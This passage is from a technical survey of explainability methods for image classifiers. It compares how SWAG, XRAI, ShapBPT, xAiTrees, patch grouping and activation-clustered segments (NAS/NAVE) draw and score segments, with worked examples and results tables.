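The average of the active filters is therefore a copy of the patch, up to scale. In an ordinary gradient, the network multiplies each filter by an outgoing weight that is as often negative as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the copies add up and the patches together reconstruct the image. With enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained.

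Convolutional networks don't need many filters to recover the input picture, because each filter covers only a small patch. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a network with 64 filters recovered the picture better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. In a deep VGG16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of a photograph of a cat. SWAG G applied to that network would cluster something like a grey copy of the photograph, and the resulting boundaries would not reflect anything learned in training.

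### Replies to the sanity checks

Training does change the map in Nie and colleagues' results. A trained network's filters match only some kinds of pattern, and patches that match no filter disappear. For example, the first layer's filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges drop out. When they loaded trained weights into VGG16 one layer at a time, the map lost more of the background with each convolutional layer. The fully connected layers that follow made almost no difference, whether trained or random.

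This is hard to reconcile with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation never changed. Both groups agree that the layers near the output have little effect on the map. They may disagree about the earlier layers because they used different networks or judged similarity differently. A map that loses its background can keep the same outlines, and so still score as similar on a measure of structure.

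A map that depends on the convolutional layers does depend on the model, since those layers are part of the network, but it contains little about the decision. Nie and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would see no difference, and VGG16 then classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed a lot, and the guided one hardly changed. Hartley's check also suggests that the guided map contains little about the decision, since most of the benefit of guided backpropagation remained when he chose the class at random. Hartley accepts that guided backpropagation fails the randomisation tests. His own check changed the class but kept the trained weights, so it doesn't show what would happen to SWAG with a random network.

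Edge detection alone does not explain SWAG's scores. With ordinary SLIC segments, Sobel edges achieved 21% of guided backpropagation's improvement over random noise on VGG16 and 24% on ResNet50. The rest may arise because the trained filters keep the edges and textures of objects and drop those of the background. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so a map of everything the filters respond to would score well on deletion even if it contained no information about how the model chooses between classes.

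Later researchers also questioned the randomisation tests themselves, arguing that the outcome depends on the images, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They reformulated the test in causal terms, using images that combine several objects or parts of objects, and guided backpropagation passed. A plausible reason is that a photograph of one object on a plain background has only one obvious thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one produce similar maps. With several objects, the trained network can respond to some more than others.

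Passing the reformulated test suggests that the map is sensitive to the model in the right circumstances, but there is still evidence that it barely changes with the class. Segment boundaries drawn from guided backpropagation probably depend on what the convolutional layers have learned to detect, and also to a large extent on the outlines already in the photograph.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

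Hartley and colleagues used Sobel edges only to score segments, not to draw them. Drawing segments from Sobel edges and scoring them with guided backpropagation would show directly whether the boundaries need a network. Other controls would test the other explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic SWAG with $w_c = 20$ | Weaker colour causes the gain of SWAG I+G | Basic SWAG improves as much |
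| Equal numbers of segments, with top-ranked segments of equal size | Smaller segments cause the gain | The gain disappears |
| Segments drawn from Sobel edges | Image edges are enough | They score as well as segments drawn from the attribution map |
| Segments drawn from the map of a network with random weights | The boundaries do not depend on training | They score as well as segments from the trained network |
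| One map for drawing and another for scoring | Closeness to the scoring map causes the gain | The gain disappears |
| LIME with the new segments, tested by insertion or ROAR | The boundaries suit deletion in particular | Only the deletion score improves |

The control with random weights would probably be the most informative. It removes only the influence of training on the segment boundaries, and leaves the photograph, the architecture and the guided backpropagation rule unchanged. The trained network's map would still score the segments, so bad scores could not hide the effect of changing the boundaries. The control needs no retraining and takes about as much computation as the original deletion test.

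Replacing guided backpropagation with a worse map, such as the ordinary gradient, would also test the circularity argument. Hartley found that most pixel-level maps had a clear advantage on deletion, but the ordinary gradient did not have one on ResNet50. If deletion scores fall because the segments are close to the pixel map, then segments drawn from the ordinary gradient and scored by it should gain much less on ResNet50, or nothing. A large gain would count against the argument.

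Researchers could also measure the share of the map's variation that each partition keeps and plot it against the deletion score for every version, weight and number of segments. If all the points fell on one curve, closeness to the map would be enough to explain the results. If segments from the trained network scored better than other segments that keep the same share, something about their boundaries would also matter. The calculation needs only the maps and segments that SWAG already produces.

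None of these controls should rely on deletion alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* reports that other researchers have applied sanity checks to faithfulness metrics and judged the metrics unreliable. On video, deletion put SWAG G first, while insertion separated SWAG G from SWAG I+G. Running insertion on photographs would take no more work than the existing deletion tests.

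## Merging or splitting appearance segments by importance

SWAG I+G puts colour and attribution into one distance and so has to balance them. Other methods avoid this by using the two signals at different stages. The image alone supplies candidate segments, and the model's response then determines what happens to them. The approaches differ in how much depends on the model:

| Operation | What the image fixes | What depends on the model |
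|---|---|---|
| Selecting | every segment | which segments the explanation shows |
| Merging | a pool of candidate segments | which of them join, and in what order |
| Splitting | a tree of possible cuts | which branches to cut further |
| Drawing | at most part of the evidence for a boundary | where the boundaries run |

The two importance-aware versions of SWAG draw boundaries, whereas the other three operations only choose among boundaries already found in the image. This means a flawed attribution map can lead them to choose the wrong boundaries but not to add false ones, though it also prevents a correct map from adding a boundary that is missing. If the black swan's face and neck share a segment in every candidate segmentation, neither selecting nor merging can separate them.

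### Selecting segments with a calibrated threshold

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use importance only to select segments. They run SLIC once on each image, keep a segment if enough of its pixels have an attribution above a threshold, and set the rest of the image to zero. In their published code, they request 50 segments and require 100 pixels above the threshold.

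The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a limit with a chosen error rate. For each held-out image, they find the highest threshold at which the classifier still predicts the same class from the remaining segments. They then choose a threshold no higher than this value for about 95% of the images. With 99 held-out images, they choose the 94th highest value.

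Alkhatib and Lowry compared selecting segments this way with selecting single pixels, using ResNet50 classifiers and six sets of images. With FastSHAP, which trains a second network to produce attributions quickly, the segments covered 57% of the image on pet photographs, while the pixels covered 82%. The segments also preserved the prediction on more test images (90.5% vs. 87.6%). On a separate set of dog and cat photographs, the segments covered more of the image than the pixels (36% vs. 19%) but preserved the prediction more often (94.9% vs. 88.7%). On flowers, the method kept 95% of the image, so it showed very little about which parts mattered to the classifier.

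The 90.5% on pets is below the 95% the user asked for. One possible reason is that the guarantee protects against leaving out a necessary segment but not against adding a harmful one. A threshold below an image's own limit keeps extra segments, which may change the prediction, for instance by bringing a second animal back into view.

### How XRAI merges overlapping segments

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, avoid relying on a single segmentation by putting several into one pool. The method has five steps:

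1. Segment the image six times with the Felzenszwalb algorithm, using scale settings of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. A higher setting gives larger segments. Ignore segments smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Widen every remaining segment by 5 pixels.
3. Compute an attribution map with integrated gradients.
4. Start with an empty mask $M$. For each segment $s$ in the pool, compute the average attribution of the pixels it would add.
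5. Add the segment with the highest average to the mask and take it out of the pool. Repeat until the mask covers the image or the pool is empty.

The order in which segments enter the mask is the importance ranking. With $A_i$ for the attribution of pixel $i$, the quantity in step 4 is

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$, averages the gradient of the output $F$ along the way, and multiplies it by the change in the pixel:

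$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A pixel identical to the baseline gets zero attribution, so a black baseline would give almost none to a black swan's feathers. XRAI uses both a black and a white baseline to prevent this.

XRAI's attributions keep their sign, and their sum over the whole image equals the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' example of a cat beside a dog, the attributions for "cat" add up to a positive number inside the cat's box and a negative number inside the dog's. XRAI can therefore rank the dog last. SWAG cannot do this reliably because it ignores the sign.

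Suppose the swan's bill has 60 pixels with attribution 0.9, the face 60 with 0.8 and the neck 120 with 0.1. Ignoring the widening, the candidates might have these averages:

| Candidate segment | At the start | After adding the bill | After adding the whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.90 | in the mask | in the mask |
| Whole head | 0.85 | 0.80 | in the mask |
| Face and neck | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
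| Water | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

XRAI adds the bill, then the face, then the neck. It can separate the face from the neck because one candidate contains the head alone. Without that candidate, XRAI would add the face and neck together at 0.33, as diluted as in an ordinary colour segment. Using six scales makes a suitable candidate more likely, but all six segment by colour, and a coarser setting will probably join the black face to the black neck before joining either to the red bill.

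In a footnote, Kapishnikov and colleagues describe another version of the gain, which averages over the whole mask after the addition instead of over the new pixels. They used that version for the published results but note that counting only the new pixels can work better, probably because averaging over the whole mask favours small additions. Suppose the mask holds the 60 bill pixels at 0.9. Adding 60 face pixels at 0.8 gives an average of 0.85, while adding 5 pixels at 0.5 gives 0.87, so the less important pixels are added first.

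### What the 5-pixel widening concedes

Segment boundaries usually follow edges in the image. Attributions on either side of a thin edge often belong together, so Kapishnikov and colleagues widen the segments to include both sides. In doing so, they concede that colour boundaries tend to cut through areas of high attribution, which is also the reason for using the attribution map to draw segments.

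The method widens segments by 5 pixels on each side, regardless of the attribution map. A 20 × 20 pixel segment can grow from 400 pixels to 900, so more than half of the widened segment is border. This widening may be too little for a long band of high attribution, and beside an unimportant edge it only adds background. The paper does not report results without the widening or with fewer segmentations, so the contribution of each is unknown.

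### How well XRAI works

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI with a form of insertion that starts from a blurred image. They plotted the classifier's performance against the compressed file size of the partly restored image rather than the number of restored pixels. The table gives the areas under the curves for accuracy and for class probability relative to its value on the full image. Higher values are better.

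| Method | ResNet50, probability | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, same baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM score almost the same on ResNet50, and XRAI is slightly ahead on Inception. Both do much better than the pixel map XRAI is based on. Part of that difference may come from measuring by file size, because scattered sharp pixels compress badly. The researchers chose file size partly because counting pixels penalises connected regions. On Hartley and colleagues' deletion test, which counts pixels, XRAI scored worse than all three versions of SWAG on ImageNet.

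Kapishnikov and colleagues also argue that regions are more reliable than pixels. They built artificial functions of two pixels in which changing either pixel destroys the prediction. Integrated gradients sometimes assigned zero attribution to one of the pixels, but the two attributions together always accounted for the output. This is weaker support than it seems, because the two pixels were the whole image. Integrated gradients guarantees that attributions account for the output when summed over a whole image, but not over a single segment of it.

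### Splitting a tree of segments with Shapley values

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) starts with the whole image and divides it further only where the classifier's response is strong. It can cut only where a binary partition tree, built from the image alone, allows.

To build the tree, the algorithm treats every pixel as a region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, until one region covers the image. The distance depends on the region that the merge would create:

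$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \text{clr}^2(T_i, T_j) \cdot \text{area}(T_i, T_j) \cdot \sqrt{\text{pr}(T_i, T_j)}$$

Here $\text{clr}^2$ is the sum of the squared colour ranges over the colour channels, and $\text{pr}$ is the perimeter. The area term keeps the tree balanced by delaying large merges.

Suppose joining the swan's face to its neck gives a region of 180 pixels with a perimeter of 60 and a colour range of 10 in each of three channels. The distance is 3 × 10² × 180 × √60, or about 418,000. Joining the face to the bill gives 120 pixels with a perimeter of 45, but a range of 180 in red and 30 in each of the other channels, so the distance is about 27.5 million. The face therefore joins the neck first, so no branch of the tree contains the head alone.

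The method then cuts the tree from the top, using Shapley values to choose the branches. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the classifier's output, taken over different combinations of the other regions. Computing this exactly for thousands of pixels is infeasible, so Rashid and colleagues use the Owen approximation, which considers only combinations that follow the tree. When $\nu(S)$ is the output with only $S$ visible, one cut of the image into $T_1$ and $T_2$ gives

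$$\phi(T_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nu(T_1 \cup T_2) - \nu(T_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\nu(T_1) - \nu(\varnothing)\big]$$

For example, suppose the output is 0 with everything hidden, 0.6 with only the swan's side visible, 0.1 with only the other side and 1.0 with both. The swan's side then gets ½(0.9) + ½(0.6) = 0.75, and the other side gets 0.25. The algorithm cuts the swan's side next, because it always chooses the region with the largest total Shapley value. It stops after a fixed number of classifier runs, then divides each remaining region's value equally among its pixels.

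Splitting a poor segment again can correct it in a way that LIME cannot. If the segment containing the face and neck has a high value, the algorithm splits it again and can give the face its own, higher score. But the face and the bill are still on different branches, so the explanation shows two important pieces instead of one head.

The rule may also miss important pixels because it chooses which regions to split by their total effect on the output. If one part of a region adds 0.4 to the output and another subtracts 0.4, the total is zero and the region may stay whole. Rashid and colleagues do not discuss this case.

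### Results against fixed partitions

The number of evaluations needed to fully expand a balanced tree grows as $4^d$ with its depth $d$, exceeding a million at depth 10. A tree that reaches the relevant object in fewer cuts therefore needs far less computation. Rashid and colleagues compared their tree with the rectangle-halving tree that the widely used SHAP software applies to images, and with LIME, whose Quick Shift segments stay fixed. They allowed the two tree methods 100, 500 or 1,000 evaluations.

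Rashid and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 274 to 621 images, covering ResNet50, two vision transformers, an object detector, facial attributes, defects in hazelnuts and an artificial model. They measured insertion, deletion and two kinds of overlap with a mask of the object or defect. They report that their tree consistently did better than the rectangles and the other methods, and that it beat most of them with 100 evaluations.

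The comparison with rectangles changes only the tree, so it shows that cuts along colour edges work better than cuts along a grid. The comparison with LIME changes the scoring rule as well as the segments, so it is weaker evidence for the benefit of splitting. None of the experiments includes a tree built from an attribution map, so they cannot show whether colour is the best guide for placing cuts.

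The artificial model's output is the visible share of the object's pixels, so the correct explanation is known exactly. Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased, but objects usually have visible outlines, which favours a tree that follows colour. A real classifier may depend on half an object, or on something beside it.

In a user study, 20 people ranked four explanations for each of four images by how well the explanations helped them understand the prediction. The colour-based tree came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. These rankings measure which explanations people preferred, not how faithful the explanations were to the classifier.

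### Trees built from attribution maps

Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, compare trees built from image edges with trees built from attribution maps. Their framework, xAiTrees, has four steps:

1. Build a tree by merging pixels and then regions. The merges follow either an edge detector designed to match human perception or an attribution map.
2. Hide each region above a minimum size and record the effect on the classifier.
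3. Find the regions whose effect stands out from that of the regions directly above and below them in the tree.
4. Add up these results from large regions to small ones, so that a small region inherits importance from the regions around it.

The last step is meant to distinguish a dog's eyes from its owner's. Both pairs may look important by themselves, but only the dog's eyes belong to a face that also matters to the prediction.

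Trees built from an attribution map give segments that reflect importance. Both kinds of tree get their scores from hiding regions, which avoids the problem of averaging a map over segments built from that same map. Comparing the two kinds of tree is also close to the Sobel-edge control missing from the SWAG experiments.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues hid the regions with the highest 25% of scores in 512 photographs of cats and dogs and counted how often the predicted class changed. A higher count is better. The table compares two ways of building the tree. "Binary" is a binary partition tree, and "watershed" grows regions outwards from low points in the edge or attribution map.

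| Network, tree and minimum region size | Image edges | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Gradient × input | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, binary, 200 pixels | 51% | 33% | 63% | 27% | 64% |
| VGG16, binary, 500 pixels | 45% | 12% | 49% | 7% | 47% |
| VGG16, watershed, 500 pixels | 31% | 43% | 41% | 41% | 31% |
| ResNet18, binary, 200 pixels | 41% | 17% | 55% | 13% | 39% |
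| ResNet18, binary, 500 pixels | 41% | 4% | 38% | 4% | 37% |
| ResNet18, watershed, 500 pixels | 35% | 32% | 34% | 30% | 30% |

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that segments based on the model are generally more faithful, but the table supports this only for some combinations. Guided backpropagation beats image edges by 12 to 14 points in a binary tree with small regions, but the advantage disappears on ResNet18 when the minimum region size rises to 500 pixels. Integrated gradients helps in the watershed tree on VGG16 but does very badly in both binary trees. Its map is grainy, which may leave few useful regions above the minimum size.

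The opposite test keeps only the selected regions, so fewer class changes are better. In a binary tree with small regions, guided backpropagation reduced the changes from 11% to 4% on VGG16 and from 19% to 18% on ResNet18. On the small images of CIFAR-10, it reduced them from 26% to 24% on VGG16 but increased them from 29% to 32% on ResNet18. In the watershed tree, integrated gradients led to more changes than image edges on both networks and both image sets, most clearly on ResNet18 with cats and dogs (42% compared with 23%).

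A method can also change the class by hiding more of the image, so the researchers divided the drop in the class output by the number of hidden pixels. For VGG16 on cats and dogs, the binary tree from guided backpropagation averaged 0.00086 per pixel, compared with 0.00023 for the tree from image edges. This suggests that larger masks do not explain its advantage over the edge tree. Grad-CAM averaged even more, 0.00112, although it changed the class in only 7% of the images. The spread for the guided-backpropagation tree was about 19 times its average, so a few images may have had a large influence on that average.

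### Detecting a biased classifier

For a test with people, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained three ResNet18 classifiers on biased photographs. In one training set, all the cats were on cushions. In another, all the dogs appeared with grids, and in the last, all the cats appeared with people. The researchers showed 34 volunteers five explained images for each classifier and method and asked what the highlighted regions were. The table gives the percentage who named the bias:

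| Explanation | Cushions | Grids | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge tree, ranking score | 18.8 | 46.9 | 36.4 |
| Integrated-gradients tree, ranking score | 0.0 | 26.5 | 39.4 |
| Edge tree, output score | 2.9 | 39.4 | 12.1 |
| Integrated-gradients tree, output score | 0.0 | 31.3 | 18.2 |
| LIME | 5.9 | 5.9 | 35.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 |

The output score measures how much the class output changes when a region is hidden. The ranking score measures how many places the image then moves in a set of images sorted by their output for the class.

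The edge tree with the ranking score did best overall, although the integrated-gradients tree was slightly ahead for people. Edges helped the volunteers more in most cases, even where attribution-based trees did better in the removal tests. The volunteers had to name the region, which is easier when it has a familiar outline. The study did not include trees from guided backpropagation, which had the best removal results. Even with the best method, more than half of the volunteers could not name each bias.

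### Grouping patches by attribution rank

*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an attribution map to group image patches that need not touch. It divides the image into a grid of patches, ranks them by attribution and assigns them to groups in that order. With 100 patches and 25 groups, the four highest-ranked patches form one group, the next four form another, and so on. The top group might contain two patches of the swan's bill, one of its eye and one of a bright ripple in the water, which would not form a superpixel because they are not all connected.

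The map only forms the groups. To rank them, the method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the group that most improves a combined score. This score rewards:

- low uncertainty in the prediction from the selected groups
- differences between the features of the selected groups
- similarity between the features of the selected part and those of the target
- a lack of such similarity in the part left over

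Chen and colleagues compared groups against single patches on 600 correctly classified bird photographs. They took the importance map from HSIC-Attribution, which masks random parts of the image to estimate how strongly the output depends on each area.

| Method | Units to rank | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over single patches | 49 | 0.1061 | 0.6903 |
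| Search over single patches | 100 | 0.1024 | 0.6159 |
| Search over single patches | 196 | 0.0853 | 0.5805 |
| HSIC-Attribution map without the search | – | 0.0647 | 0.6843 |
| Search over groups from that map | 25 | 0.0613 | 0.7262 |

The groups perform best on both measures, but the map alone achieves about 86% of their improvement in deletion over the best set of single patches. For insertion, the map alone does slightly worse than 49 single patches, so the groups' improvement depends on combining the map with the search.

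Grouping can also join patches that should be separate. On 400 misclassified birds, Chen and colleagues searched for the part of each image that gave the correct class the highest confidence. That confidence averaged 0.524 with 100 single patches and 0.451 with groups from the same kind of map. The groups still had the better insertion score, 0.177 compared with 0.152.

Later methods in this line return to appearance-only segments. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) divides the image with SLICO, a version of SLIC that automatically balances colour and position, and ranks the segments with a similar search. *Less is More* (2025), a successor with nearly the same title as Chen and colleagues' paper, speeds up the search by filling the ranking from both ends. After each round, it puts the most useful region at the top and looks for the least useful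 one among a few low-scoring candidates.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, also start from SLICO segments, using 64 per image in their classification tests. They argue that small segments can break up evidence that only works in combination, so a search that adds one segment at a time may miss it. Their CoPAIR method groups segments by position, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and starts the search from the best combination. Segments in that combination that add little go back into the pool. Their TRACE method samples whole sets of a fixed size and increasingly favours segments that appear in the best sets. Both methods use the classifier's response to decide which segments belong together, but the segment outlines still come from the image.

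## Segments clustered from a network's activations

Segments can be drawn from a classifier's activations as well as from attribution maps. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes, one list for every location in the image, and a clustering algorithm can group locations whose lists are similar. The resulting segments count as importance-aware because changing the classifier changes the activations and can move the boundaries. The term fits SWAG's segments better, though, because attributions estimate what the network's output depends on. Activations show what the network represents at a location, which it may represent strongly without using.

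### Strong activations that do not affect the score

Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, end with two simple steps. They average the last layer's activations over all locations, then multiply the average by a list of weights for each class. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, point out that the order of these steps makes no difference, so the class score is also an average of contributions from the individual locations:

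$$y_j = \left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} h_r\right)\cdot c_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} h_r \cdot c_j$$

Here $h_r$ is the list of activations at location $r$, $R$ is the number of locations, and $c_j$ holds the weights for class $j$. A feature with zero weight in $c_j$ adds nothing to the score, however strong its activation is.

Suppose the last layer has three features, for sky, water and swans, and the weights for "black swan" are 0, 0 and 1:

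| Location | Sky | Water | Swan | Contribution to "black swan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open water | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Water beside the swan | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Clustering these activations separates the sky from the water, although both contribute the same amount. It also groups the two water locations because their lists point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.97), even though one contributes three times as much as the other.

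Activations don't depend on which class the user asks about, so the segments stay fixed when the user compares classes, as in basic SWAG. A separate attribution map can then score the segments, which largely avoids the circularity of SWAG I+G and SWAG G.

### Neuro-Activated Superpixels step by step

Boubekki and colleagues call their method Neuro-Activated Superpixels, or NAS. It needs no extra training and has six steps:

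1. Run the image through the classifier and keep the activations from several depths. For a ResNet, depth 0 is the output of the first pooling layer, and depths 1 to 4 are the outputs of the four main blocks.
2. Enlarge the grid of activations from each depth to a common size.
3. At every location, divide the activations from each depth by their length (the root of the summed squares), so that only their proportions matter.
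4. Divide them again by one plus the number of channels $c_l$ at that depth.
5. Join the results from all depths into one long list per location.
6. Group the lists into $K$ clusters with k-means.

Unlike SLIC, NAS does not use coordinates for clustering, so a cluster can cover several separate places. In a photograph of a monkey, for example, the white tail forms a separate segment but belongs to the same cluster as the white fur on the back. NAS also does not limit the size of a segment, so a head that fills half the picture can remain a single segment.

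Steps 3 and 4 determine how much influence each depth has. For two locations $p$ and $q$, with an angle $\theta_l$ between their activations at depth $l$, the squared distance that k-means uses works out as

$$d^2(p,q) = \sum_l \frac{2\,(1-\cos\theta_l)}{(1+c_l)^2}$$

Boubekki and colleagues intend the two steps to balance layers with different numbers of channels. But step 3 already gives every layer's list a length of 1, so step 4 gives more weight to the shallower layers, which have fewer channels. In ResNet18, depth 2 has 128 channels and depth 4 has 512, so the same angle counts about 16 times as much at depth 2 as at depth 4 ((513/129)² ≈ 16).

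The black swan shows the effect. Suppose its face resembles the neck at depth 2, where colour still matters, and resembles the bill at depth 4, where the network represents heads. The last column multiplies the distances by 129² to make them readable:

| Pair | Similarity at depth 2 | Similarity at depth 4 | $d^2$ without step 4 | $d^2$ with step 4 (× 129²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and neck | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
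| Face and bill | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.41 |

The face is closer to the bill without step 4, but adding that step puts it much closer to the neck, as in a colour segmentation. NAS therefore also has a balancing problem, but between layers instead of between colour and attribution.

When Boubekki and colleagues left out steps 3 and 4, the segments from VGG16 still looked good, but those from ResNet18 and ResNet50 looked worse. In a follow-up, *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) present nearly the same algorithm under the name NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations). They trained a separate classifier to predict an image's class from the share of the image in each cluster. On STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right 86.2% of the time with both steps and 90.2% without step 4.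 Leaving out step 4 lowered the score for how well the segments matched objects only from 60.5% to 59.3%. Dividing by the channel count seems to lose some information about the class but give slightly better outlines.

### Layer depth and the person beside the car

Segments from the shallowest layer closely follow edges in the image, and adding clusters only divides the picture more finely by colour and brightness. Deeper layers give simpler segments that correspond more to objects, but their grids are coarser. Combining layers of different depths is therefore a compromise between sharp outlines and object-level content.

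Boubekki and colleagues compared segmentations of an STL-10 photograph of a person standing in front of a car. SLIC and the Felzenszwalb algorithm split the person into parts. NAS, which grouped activations from depths 2 to 4 of a ResNet18 into five clusters, put the person in the same segment as the wheels. STL-10 has a class for cars but none for people, and the researchers concluded that the network does not treat the person as relevant to classifying the image.

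Their own variations weaken this conclusion. With ten clusters, the person got her own segment from the same layers. With five clusters, she also got one when the shallowest layer was included. The network therefore represents her, though less distinctly in the deeper layers. Whether she gets her own segment with five clusters also depends on what else is in the picture. K-means adds variation because it starts from random centres, and two runs with the same settings divided this photograph differently.

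In the follow-up paper, Boubekki and colleagues repeated the example 20 times for each of three versions of ResNet18. They gave every segment its average colour and then averaged the runs, so that a pink silhouette would appear if the segments often followed the person. An untrained network produced no silhouette. With ten clusters, a network trained on STL-10 produced one, but with five the silhouette blended into the objects behind the person. For a network trained on ImageNet, they report a silhouette with both five and ten clusters, although a later sentence in the paper implies that there was none with five.

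They attribute the difference to ImageNet having a "person" class, but the standard 1,000 classes include only narrow ones for people, such as "groom" and "scuba diver", though people appear in many of the photographs. ImageNet also has more than 200 times as many labelled training images as STL-10, which could improve the segments for all kinds of objects. Adding a class for people to STL-10 and retraining would be a cleaner test. Even then, a missing segment would not prove that the person has no effect on the car score. Testing that would require hiding her in the image and running the classifier again.

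### How much the segments depend on training

Replacing a trained network with a random one, a control missing from the SWAG experiments, is part of the NAVE study. Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations of a small vision transformer into five groups and compared the segments with boxes that people had drawn around objects. For each image they picked the segment that fitted a box best, and counted a success if the overlap exceeded 50%. Choosing with knowledge of the boxes inflates the scores, but it does so for SLIC too:

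| Source of the segments | VOC07 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on ImageNet | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| Transformer trained on STL-10 | 44.2% | 51.3% |
| Transformer trained on chest X-rays | 42.8% | 42.7% |
| Transformer with random weights | 45.2% | 48.0% |
| SLIC | 43.1% | 38.5% |

Training on ImageNet makes a large difference, so the segments reflect more than the architecture and the edges in the photograph. But the size of the difference depends on the number of clusters. With three clusters instead of five, the random network rises to 52.6% on VOC07 and the ImageNet network falls to 62.0%, so the gap shrinks from about 23 points to about 9.

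The researchers also trained ResNet50 networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For some of the networks, they added a small black box to every training image without pneumonia, creating a known shortcut because the box alone was enough to identify those images. When the box appeared in a new X-ray, these networks' activations formed one or two clusters around it. In the network trained with boxes but without random alterations to the images, the segments no longer divided most of the chest into organs. This suggests that activation segments can reveal a shortcut, but the published comparison shows only two X-rays. In one of them, a box also changed the segments of networks trained without boxes.

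A network does not need to be a classifier to produce good object segments. The same transformer architecture reached 62.7% on VOC07 after training with DINO, which uses no class labels. Such a network has no class score to explain, so the match between its segments and objects cannot be evidence of what a class score depends on. The NAVE paper acknowledges that its method does not aim to explain predictions. This is a narrower claim than the one made for NAS, which was meant to isolate the regions relevant to the prediction.

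In transformers, the clustered activations can also have no effect at all on the class score. A transformer computes a list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image, plus a class token that collects information for the decision. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) notes that in most transformer classifiers only the class token feeds the final decision, so the training objective does not act on the last layer's patch tokens. Replacing all of those patch tokens with zeros would leave the class score unchanged. NAVE clusters these tokens when it explains a transformer. Its segments may still reflect earlier layers that affect the score, but the tokens it clusters do not affect the score themselves. NAS uses every second block starting from the third, so it avoids the last layer of a standard 12-block transformer.

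*SAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a transformer for medical images, points out that self-attention repeatedly mixes information between patches. In a late layer, the token at the swan's bill may therefore hold information from the water or the neck. A segment drawn around such tokens shows where the network stores similar information, which may not be where that information came from.

### Locating birds

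Boubekki and colleagues tested the effect of NAS on existing attribution maps by averaging each map over the segments and drawing a box around the important area. They used 5,794 test photographs from CUBv2, a version of the CUB200 bird collection, and counted the boxes that overlapped the true box by at least 30, 50 or 70%. One of the maps comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. These are the results for ResNet18 with ten clusters. The changes are in percentage points:

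| Attribution map | Correct at 30% | Change with SLIC | Change with NAS | Correct at 70% | Change with SLIC | Change with NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 68.8% | +5.0 | −1.1 | 9.9% | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| LRP | 95.4% | −1.5 | −3.8 | 24.0% | −11.5 | +9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97.4% | −1.0 | −3.0 | 9.9% | +1.1 | +21.1 |
| RISE | 65.3% | +0.9 | +2.6 | 5.7% | +0.1 | +7.0 |
| XRAI | 63.2% | +0.8 | +2.0 | 6.0% | +0.2 | +5.3 |

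NAS improves every map at 70% overlap, and for Grad-CAM++ it triples the share of correct boxes. Grad-CAM++ highlights a blurred patch on a coarse grid, so it probably gains most from a bird-shaped segment. At 30% overlap, a rough patch is usually enough, and NAS makes three of the five maps worse. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that a map with one value per segment loses the smoothness that helps at this level.

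They describe the improvement at 70% overlap as consistent across methods and networks, but LRP on VGG16 is an exception. NAS lowers its share of correct boxes by 7.2 points at 30% overlap, 13.2 at 50% and 8.2 at 70%. Before averaging, the LRP map already gave correct boxes 44.9% of the time at 70% overlap, the best of any map, so averaging had less room to improve it and removed more detail. SLIC lowered the share even more at that level, by 22.4 points.

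These results favour activation segments for finding whole objects, but agreement with a box drawn by a person is weak evidence of faithfulness to the network. If a network tells two bird species apart by the head, a segment around the whole bird will match the box better than a segment around the head, even though it explains the network's decision less accurately.

### Hiding the least important segments first

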